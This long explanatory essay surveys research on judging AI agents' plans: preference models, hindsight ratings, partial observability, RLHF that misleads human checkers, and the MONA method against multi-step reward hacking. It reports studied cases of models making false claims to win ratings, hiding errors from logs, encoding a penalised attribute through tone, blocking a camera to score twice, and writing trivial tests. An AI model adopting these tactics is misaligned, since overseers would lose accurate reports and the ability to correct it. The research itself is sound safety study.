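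*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of records of agents using software tools. The judge has to pick the better record in each pair. Many of the worse records contain a single subtle fault, such as an outdated assumption. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 69 per cent. On the hardest planning tasks with several user requests, GPT-5 scored only 46 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

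Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). It dropped sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell more steeply for judges that read both records together than for reward models that score each record separately. The longest single record has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so inputs of over 32,000 tokens must contain two unusually long records, and there are probably few such inputs.

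The number of turns in a record had a less regular effect. Average accuracy rose from 59 per cent for records of up to five turns to 68 per cent for those of 16 to 20, then fell to 58 per cent for those of more than 30. On these longest records, general language models scored 66 per cent and the reward models 52 per cent.

The judges' mistakes suggest that they gave too much credit for visible activity. They tended to favour agents that made unnecessary tool calls or repeated a failed command unchanged. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original request.

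A panel of AI judges decided which record in each pair was better, so these scores measure agreement with other AI models. Two people independently checked 291 pairs and agreed well with each other, though less well on complex planning than on safety. If the panel also made more mistakes on long records, some of the apparent fall in accuracy could come from wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues also had an agent attempt each task in a separate tool-use benchmark four times, then asked a judge to choose one of the four records. The agent scored 49.3 per cent when the choice was random and 55.1 per cent when Qwen-Plus was the judge, and it would have scored 61.5 per cent with a perfect judge. A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time can therefore achieve about half of the possible improvement over random choice. But the agent had to carry out all four attempts before the judge could choose,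 so this method does not help with a plan that people can run only once.

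## What AI systems learn from ratings based on forecasts

When judges wrongly expect a plan to succeed, they rate it highly. The reward model trained on those ratings then gives similar plans high scores, and the planner learns to produce more of them. For example, Planorama's users preferred plans with fewer steps, so a planner trained on their choices would probably learn to write short plans even where extra steps would help. The harm from a mistaken forecast depends partly on what the developer takes a rating to mean.

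### Three readings of a preference

In a common form of RLHF, a judge sees two segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and says which is better. The developer then has to work backwards from the choice to what the judge wants. That requires an assumption about how the judge scored the segments, and researchers have proposed three:

| Score | Formula | What the judge compares |
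| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ | The reward collected during the segment |
| Regret (lower is better) | $\sum_t [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)]$ | How far each action fell short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$ | The reward so far plus what the judge expects to follow |

Here $r$ is the reward for each action. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward still to come from situation $s$ if the agent acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as well as possible. $V$ without a star is the judge's forecast of the reward still to come when the segment ends, and it may be wrong.

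Partial return leaves out what happens after a segment ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two segments of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, it escapes with a scrape and loses some reward. The first segment has the higher partial return, though almost anyone would choose the second.

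*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses a robot looking for treasure to show how a judge's beliefs affect their comparisons. In a simplified version, the robot stands on square 1 of a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. Reaching the treasure on square 9 adds 10 to its score, and each step subtracts 1. Two judges each compare one step left with two steps right. One knows that the corridor ends in a wall, while the other wrongly believes that it wraps round, so that stepping left from square 0 leads to the treasure.

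| Score | One step left | Two steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Regret, in the real corridor | 2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge who knows about the wall | 0 | 2 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge who believes it wraps round | 8 | 4 |

The first judge prefers taking two steps right. A developer who assumes the judge compares partial returns will conclude that squares 2 and 3 are rewarding in themselves, but the judge likes them only because they lead to the treasure. If the learned reward for these squares is high enough, the robot will earn more reward by moving back and forth between them than by reaching the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A judge may often prefer segments where the opponent loses a queen, but the system should learn that the judge wants to win.

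The second judge prefers one step left. A developer who assumes regret also assumes that the judge knows the corridor and can recognise good moves. The choice then makes sense only if something valuable lies at the left end, so the robot learns to go there. A developer who assumes bootstrapped return can instead attribute the choice to the judge's high forecast for square 0. The robot can then learn that the judge wants the treasure, and use its own, correct map to reach it.

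### Separating goals from forecasts

A developer can't tell from one choice whether a judge likes a square or expects something good to follow it. But if two segments end on the same square, the judge's forecast of what follows is the same for both, so only the reward along the way differs. Both judges would rather reach square 3 in two steps than in four, whatever they believe about the end of the corridor. For the shop's payment plan, a developer could ask the user to compare two ways of reaching the same half-converted program. The user's choice would show how much they mind delay or risk without requiring them to predict what happens next.

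Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated judges who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. The judges were not perfectly consistent. They chose one segment over another with a probability that depends on the difference between the scores, a formula that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } h \text{ over } h') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(h'))}}$$

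A difference of 4, as for the mistaken judge in the corridor, gives 98 per cent. The program recovered the same goal from both judges, but in a world with only 25 squares it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. It learned faster when the segments in each pair ended on the same square.

They also proved that the method works in general if a reward function can express what the judge wants, and if the judge prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The proof also requires the imagined future to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts, which means the judge has to believe that the effects of any segment eventually fade. This is a serious restriction for long plans, because the ones that most need checking may do something irreversible, such as deleting the shop's only copy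 of its customer records.

Assuming that a judge uses bootstrapped return is also fairly safe when they actually use another score. A judge who ignores the future, for example, is one whose forecast is always zero. But if the judge calculates regret from false beliefs, none of the three assumptions about their score is guaranteed to recover their goal.

The evidence from real people is less complete. Knox and colleagues collected preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. This supports the idea that people consider what will happen after a segment ends, but it doesn't show how accurately they forecast it. When two segments start from the same place and chance plays no part, regret and bootstrapped return rank them identically if the judge's forecasts are right, but can rank them differently if the forecasts are wrong. Knox and colleagues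 say their assumption that people can recognise the best actions will hold less well where people have less expertise.

Even so, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many researchers have trained systems on real people's preferences while assuming partial return. A developer can also change how judges choose. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea.

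The choice of reading matters less for a run that has finished. If two runs start from the same place and nothing can follow either of them, the judge has nothing left to forecast. If chance also plays no part, all three scores rank the runs the same way. When a chatbot gives advice or a plan, most of the consequences come after the conversation ends, so its answer is not a finished run, though it may look like one.

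### Training on hindsight

A system that talks to its judge can cause a mistaken forecast as well as benefit from one. Suppose a chatbot is advising a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution, and a particular model has a 30 per cent chance of having it. Buying the television is worth 1 to the shopper if it is suitable and −1 if it isn't, so the expected value is −0.4. If the chatbot gives the true probability, the shopper doesn't buy it and gets 0. If the chatbot claims that the television is suitable and the shopper becomes 95 per cent sure, the shopper expects a value of 0.9 and rates the chatbot accordingly.

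| | Value the shopper expects (foresight) | Average real value (hindsight) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer, no purchase | 0 | 0 |
| False claim, purchase | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Training on foresight ratings therefore rewards the false claim, while training on hindsight ratings penalizes it. The chatbot can learn to make the false claim without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the rating.

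Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their shopping experiments, in which the AI model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and the judges. The researchers scored each customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. When they trained the small model Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, average satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 reached 0.97, but average true utility fell to −0.71. At least 71 per cent of the simulated customers must therefore have bought something unsuitable.

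Next, the judge saw a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the forecasts did not have to be very good. The simulator's mistakes matter less because it never sees what the chatbot told the customer.

The later study with 200 human shoppers used chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Half of the shoppers used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight.

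| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' first ratings were not significantly correlated with how well they had done.

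People took part in this test but not in the training, which used an AI judge to simulate them. To check that the AI judge resembled people, the researchers had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with it every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74 per cent of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 tries. The chatbots were also small and are now old. But the difference in utility between the two groups of shoppers is large, and the mechanism does not depend on the model's size.

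Hindsight ratings also fail to correct faults that the judge still can't see. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable machine and never learned about the cheaper one, so the hindsight rating would not have revealed the error.

Applying the method to long plans is much harder, because somebody has to simulate them. Liang and colleagues proved that $N$ steps of hindsight can misstate the difference in value between two courses of action by at most

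$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 90 after ten steps, when the total at stake is only 100. It falls below 1 only after about 460 steps.

The simulator must also predict each step. In the shop, it only had to look up whether a product had a feature. Predicting how a payment system will behave is the same problem the human judge faces, and Kaddour and colleagues found that AI models were overconfident about programming tasks that took minutes. Simulated hindsight removes the planner's reason to mislead the judge, but it can't produce an accurate forecast if neither the judge nor the simulator can make one. Rewarding outcomes may also teach an agent to produce them in unwanted ways over many steps.

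### Judges who see only part of what happened

The dishwasher customer had hindsight but incomplete information. Leon Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 what can go wrong when an agent learns from judges in that position. For each run, compare its true value with the value the judge infers from what they can see. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overrates the agent's runs, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underrate them. Then

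$$\text{average rating} = \text{average true value} + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training produces an agent that gets better ratings than the best possible agent but is really worse. The difference $E^+ - E^-$ must then be larger for the trained agent, which leaves two possibilities, and both can happen at once:

- In deceptive inflation, $E^+$ has risen. The agent gets better ratings by making the judge overrate it more.
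- In overjustification, $E^-$ has fallen. The agent gives up some real value to stop the judge from underrating it.

Suppose an agent changes the shop's payment settings, and success is worth 1. The user sees only a log. If it shows an error, they give a rating of 0, and if it shows none, they cautiously give 0.9. Three agents might behave as follows:

| Agent | True value | Average rating | $E^+$ | $E^-$ |
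| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works 80% of the time and leaves errors in the log | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Hides errors, so some go unrepaired, and works 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Works 80% of the time and writes a full report that costs 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent is the best and gets the lowest rating. Training on these ratings would favour the agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. If the developer made hiding errors impossible, training would favour the agent that writes long reports, which is overjustification. Overjustification is the milder problem, and a user might reasonably give up something for a clearer account. But in this example they give up more than the information is worth to them.

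Liang and colleagues distinguish Lang's problem, in which judges misperceive what has already happened, from their own, in which shoppers mispredicted what would happen. The two problems are closely related when someone rates a plan in advance, because the rater can't see any of the outcome. A planner can then raise its ratings by leaving out a step's known risks, or by adding backups and checks that reassure the user more than they help.

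### Working out what the judge believed

A developer who knew what a judge believed could account for those beliefs when interpreting the judge's ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of the simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If the developer knows the judge believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the high rating as approval of grasping. Training can then reward real grasping instead of the pose that misled the judge.

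They describe each run by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The judge's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{\text{features}} (\text{believed strength}) \times (\text{how much the judge likes it})$$

Suppose the shop owner cares only about whether the new payment system works and whether the shop goes offline for a day. They believe that two plans each have a 0.9 chance of working, but that only the second takes the shop offline. If they rate the first plan 90 and the second 60, then a working system is worth 100 points to them and a day offline takes away 30. If the AI system has good reason to put the first plan's chance at 0.5, it can keep the owner's goals but replace their forecast, and value the plan at 50 instead of 90.

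This calculation works only if the judge's beliefs vary enough. If the owner had rated only the second plan, the developer would know that 0.9 times the value of success, minus the penalty for a day offline, equals 60, but many pairs of numbers fit that equation. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. They prove that it is complete when every combination of features that can occur can be written as a weighted sum of the judge's beliefs about the things they might observe.

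The developer also needs to know what those beliefs are. If the developer thinks the owner gave both plans a 0.6 chance of working, when the owner actually gave them 0.9, they will calculate that success is worth 150. The system will then take the shop offline for a day to gain 20 percentage points in the chance of success, when the owner would want at least 30.

Lang and Forré concede that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person has in mind. They therefore prove that a looser model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of goals and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is preliminary, and no experiment supports it. In the case of the diamond in the vault, Christiano, Cotra and Xu treated a reporter that worked out what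 a person would believe as a dangerous failure. A developer using Lang and Forré's approach needs that same prediction, along with a separate and honest account of what will happen.

Users can also pass on a mistaken forecast without rating anything, when they write down a goal. Suppose the shop owner tells an agent to minimise failed payments, expecting it to fix bugs. The agent instead stops accepting the types of card that fail most often. It has followed the instruction, which the owner chose because they wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

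In a formal account of this problem published in 2024, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan describe it as a mismatch of expectations. The user picks a goal that would produce the behaviour they have in mind if the agent and its surroundings were as the user imagines. In their method, the agent infers the user's expectations from the stated goal and asks the user about any that remain unclear. In the shop, the agent might ask whether the owner expects customers to be able to use all their current cards. They tested the method on small, standard planning problems. A 20-step software plan involves many more expectations, and users may not think of some of them until they see them violated.

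### Answers that became more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this danger with human judges, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then checked each model's outputs from before and after the training, without being told which were which. The 35 people who checked answers had three minutes for each and could read the story. The ten students who checked programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

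For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
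| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general reward | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the models were hardly more often correct. The judges seemed to be trying at least as hard, since those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test a judge wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges depended more on their tests.

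The results for stories now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

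Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer language model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their run of the original set-up. Something besides the missing text must therefore have contributed to the original result.

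The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they corrected only one of the three experiments. The programming result may be more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many developers shorten texts this way, and that they had hidden the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges with no time to check a long source.

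That defence describes standard training poorly, but it fits the rating of long plans quite well. Someone who approves the payment plan usually lacks the facts that determine whether it will work. A reward model trained on such approvals can learn what a convincing plan looks like but very little about which plans succeed. In the corrected experiment, the model became more accurate when the reward model could check its answers against the story, which suggests that access to the relevant facts would help. But when nobody has carried out a plan, some of the facts needed to check it do not exist yet.

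## Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

Hindsight ratings correct a judge's forecasts by bringing results into the training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose training an agent on the judge's forecasts and keeping later results out, which is almost the opposite. They call this myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent gets no credit for what happens after its current step, so it learns to plan ahead only in ways its judge can follow. They designed the method for future systems whose bad behaviour people might not notice, and so could not correct by changing the reward.

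### Two ways to make an agent plan ahead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent plans ahead because each action earns credit for the rewards that follow it. In situation $s_i$, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum and puts a judge's estimate in its place:

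$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is the task's reward for the action itself, such as a point for a program that passes its tests. The approval $r^A$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent is setting up error logs early in the shop's payment plan. It can use ordinary logs or logs that miss some errors, and the incomplete logs would make its later work look better than it is.

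| Choice | Immediate reward plus approval | Later rewards | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logs | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Logs that miss errors | 0.4 | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours the faulty logs, but MONA favours the ordinary ones because the user rates the faulty logs slightly lower. To do that, the user only has to find them slightly odd, not realise that they would hide anything. If the user instead found the faulty logs tidier and gave them 0.6, MONA would favour them too.

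The faulty logs are the first part of a multi-step reward hack, a strategy that takes at least two steps to earn a high reward for something the designer would not want. MONA is meant to remove the reason to learn such strategies. It does nothing about an action that earns an undeserved rating by itself.

### What the incentive theorem establishes

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent fewer control incentives than ordinary training does. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has such an incentive over every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has one only over the action's immediate result, its immediate reward and the approval it receives. The proof is short because later rewards don't appear in the quantity that MONA maximises.

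Under the theorem, the agent therefore still has a reason to make its current action look good to the judge. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and the trained agent may behave differently. An agent could still carry out a long reward hack if every step happened to look best to the judge. In *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might have picked up its own goals and take one step that commits its later selves to them. Training would not reward that step, but it would not rule it out either.

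The researchers looked for a stronger guarantee but found a counterexample. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, for a total of 91, while a second gives −1, then 10, then −100, for a total of −91. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path, one that counts two rewards takes the second, and one that counts all three takes the first again. So a longer planning horizon does not always produce a higher score, and an agent with a short horizon can find a long strategy by luck. The researchers think an agent is much less likely to find a reward hack this way than by optimising for it, but that is a judgement about typical tasks and not part of the theorem.

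### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that did little more than pass them. It received more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did much worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The pattern appeared across ten training runs for each method.

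The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected the training in subtle ways.

In the second task, the agent decided on invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

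The MONA agent scored close to 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, and its summaries almost never triggered the penalty, but it had learned to convey nationality through their tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

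The third task was a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recalculates the final rates from the original researchers' released data, so it is not an independent replication. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. MONA can also remove cheating that an agent has already learned. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop.

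The first two tasks have only two steps each, and the third has up to 50 very simple ones. A fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave no clear result because the agents with ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected.

In the two language-model tasks, ordinary training went wrong even though it included a rating of the first step. Rating each step an agent takes is called process supervision, and researchers have used it to train models on mathematics problems. Developers who use it usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of its ratings and final reward. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later. Lindner told Filan that some people had once used "process supervision" to mean what his group now calls MONA, but that the term's meaning had drifted.

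### How good the judge has to be

MONA relies entirely on the judge for guidance about the future, so the researchers used the grid world to test how accurate the judge's forecasts need to be. They trained a program that pushes in one box and stops, and set the approval of each action to the reward that this program would go on to collect. They then added random errors to the approval and varied the agent's planning horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count in training. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary training.

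An agent with a horizon of one step behaved well when approval was perfect, but often failed to finish the task when approval was noisy. A longer horizon made up for the judge's mistakes, but if it was too long, the agent learned to block the camera. Lindner estimated that the agent behaved as intended with horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps, and he was surprised by how little the noise mattered.

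Developers of a real system would struggle to find that range. The researchers could see where cheating began because they knew what it looked like, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise cheating. The researchers accept that a developer would have to guess cautiously. Very noisy approval also led to more cheating than no approval at all, so a poor enough judge can make the agent less safe as well as less competent.

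The errors in this test were random and averaged zero, but people's errors about plans often have a pattern. For example, Planorama's users favoured short plans, and expert reviewers overrated AI-written research ideas. Lindner agreed that a consistent bias could be worse than noise, and said it is an open question whether people's biases ever favour the first steps of a reward hack. He expects they usually don't, because those steps tend to look strange.

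The judge has to rate the first step of a reward hack lower than an honest alternative, but doesn't have to detect the hack itself. Filan pointed out that if the judge in the programming task had cared only about correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer thorough ones. Lindner replied that the judge probably also had a slight preference for more comprehensive tests, as a person would, though his group had not run the experiment with a judge that lacked this preference.

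Heath tried a less idealised judge in the grid world. Heath trained two simple statistical models on examples, one to estimate the chance that the agent would behave as intended and the other to estimate the chance that it would cheat. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best reported run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the agent could hardly do the task, so it had few chances to cheat. Some of the models' training examples were also labelled as cheating, and a judge who can't recognise cheating couldn't provide those labels. So far, the result is only weak evidence of how well MONA works with a realistic judge.

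### When results leak into the approval

If a developer tries to improve the judge's forecasts by checking what happens after each step, the approval comes to depend on the outcome, and the reward hack can return. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rating of each summary with a test in which a second copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, read the summary and made a decision, and they scored that decision. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the second copy responded to the tone.

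Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| The judge predicts how the task would go if the judge took over after this action | Rejects actions that only the agent could follow up |
| The judge predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rejects actions whose point the judge cannot see |
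| The judge asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing how the agent would get it |
| The judge finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can steer the judge into completing a reward hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Removes only the reward hacks that the simulator cannot reproduce |
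| The agent finishes the task in reality | Same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. They support their ranking with an argument and one experiment, and leave it to others to test the whole range.

It also implies that a more accurate forecaster is not always a safer judge. Filan described three judges of an action that sets up a reward hack. The first doesn't foresee that the action will lead to a high score, so gives it no special approval. The second sees the whole scheme and disapproves. The third foresees the high score but not the cheating that will produce it, and so approves. Lindner thought the third kind of judge would be rare, though he agreed that a prediction market could behave this way.

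The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection in 2020, before MONA existed. In his example, an AI system is writing a book. A judge reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that such a strategy could earn the highest possible approval, but he doubted that training would find it, because each small change towards it would also have to look better to the judge.

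### Good plans that the judge rejects

MONA doesn't teach an agent plans that the judge can't follow, even when those plans are good. Farquhar and colleagues say it would struggle to produce AlphaGo's move 37, because the move's value surprised experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought a top player of the time might have rated the move highly, though he noted that people who saw it played were not sure why it was the best one. He suggested measuring this limitation by training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes.

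An agent trained on approval for each step should become at least somewhat stronger than the expert who judges it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals exactly how well an expert would do by taking over after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert would normally test the payment system next, giving a 0.6 chance of success, but can see that backing up the records first would raise it to 0.7. The agent makes the backup, and can find similar improvements at every later step. But if the expert's estimates are slightly wrong, the agent can also lose a little at every step, up to twice the expert's largest error.

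Lindner is optimistic because he often recognises a good research proposal that he could not have thought of himself. But experts' scores barely predicted which research ideas would work, which gives some reason for caution. An agent trained on such scores would learn to propose ideas that please experts.

Whether approving each step is better than rewarding the outcome depends on how often an unfamiliar strategy with a high score is really a reward hack. Suppose the judge understands a method worth 0.7, while ordinary training finds unfamiliar methods that appear to be worth 0.9. If a share $h$ of the unfamiliar methods are worthless, their average value is $0.9(1-h)$, so the familiar method is better once $h$ exceeds 22 per cent. If the bad methods are harmful, with a value of −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 11 per cent. The developer can't measure $h$ when nobody can recognise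 the bad methods.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures and do not trust monitoring to catch them.

### Steps small enough to judge

An agent can still deceive the judge within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases in its own tests, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner points out that chatbot training that rates one answer at a time is already close to MONA. The chatbot that made false claims about televisions and the models whose wrong answers became more convincing are therefore examples of single-step deception, which MONA does not prevent.

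The researchers propose keeping steps short enough to judge accurately. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent could neither do catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, a developer might let an agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. How long a safe step can be depends on the reward hack. In a version of the grid world where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without cheating when it needed more boxes.

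Short steps make it easier to see what an action does but harder to judge how much it contributes to the plan. A user can easily confirm that an agent has renamed a database column, but must understand the rest of the payment plan to say whether the new name helps. As Leike and colleagues pointed out, feedback on actions leaves this credit assignment problem to the user. Ordinary training solves it by trying many sequences of actions and seeing which ones earn reward. Under MONA, the user has to judge every step before seeing the outcome. If the 20-step payment plan becomes 1,000 small actions, the user has to make 1,000 forecasts, or a reward model has to imitate the user's forecasts.

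The judge can at least see how the earlier steps turned out. In the discussion below the blog post, a reader worried that training would produce actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. One reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table: if the judge carelessly approves a click on the menu, the judge can then see the mistake and approve going back, so the agent may be inefficient but not useless. The same reply recommended showing the judge the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes. This works when mistakes are easy to undo, but it would not help if the approved step deleted the shop's customer records.

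### Foresight or hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues disagree directly with Liang and colleagues, who proposed showing judges a simulated outcome before they rate a chatbot. Liang's group wants to keep the judge's own forecast out of the rating because the system can manipulate it, but Farquhar's group relies on that forecast because a system can manipulate outcomes too. They argue that rating in hindsight addresses a single-step problem, telling users what they want to hear, but encourages multi-step reward hacking. They would keep foresight ratings and counter single-step deception with other methods, such as giving judges AI assistance.

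Each group's evidence comes from a task in which the danger it worries about was large. Liang's shoppers had one conversation with a chatbot that could mislead them about a television but not change it. In the loan task, the summary could influence the decision that determined its own rating, and the data rewarded using nationality. Neither experiment compared the two methods on a task where the system could both mislead the judge beforehand and tamper with the result afterwards, as an agent working on the payment plan could.

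Manipulated forecasts are the larger danger when the system supplies most of what the judge knows and a single step can do the harm. Judging the step in hindsight is then better, if the result arrives soon and the system can't alter it. For example, if an agent claims that the new provider accepts a certain card, a test payment is better evidence than the user's opinion of the claim.

Manipulated outcomes are the larger danger when the agent acts over many steps and can change the records, sensors or tests that people use to check the result. If the agent also built the dashboard that reports failed payments, a dashboard showing no failures six weeks later is weak evidence, and the user may do better to ask at each step whether the change makes sense. People must also rely on foresight when an action is irreversible and nobody can simulate it.

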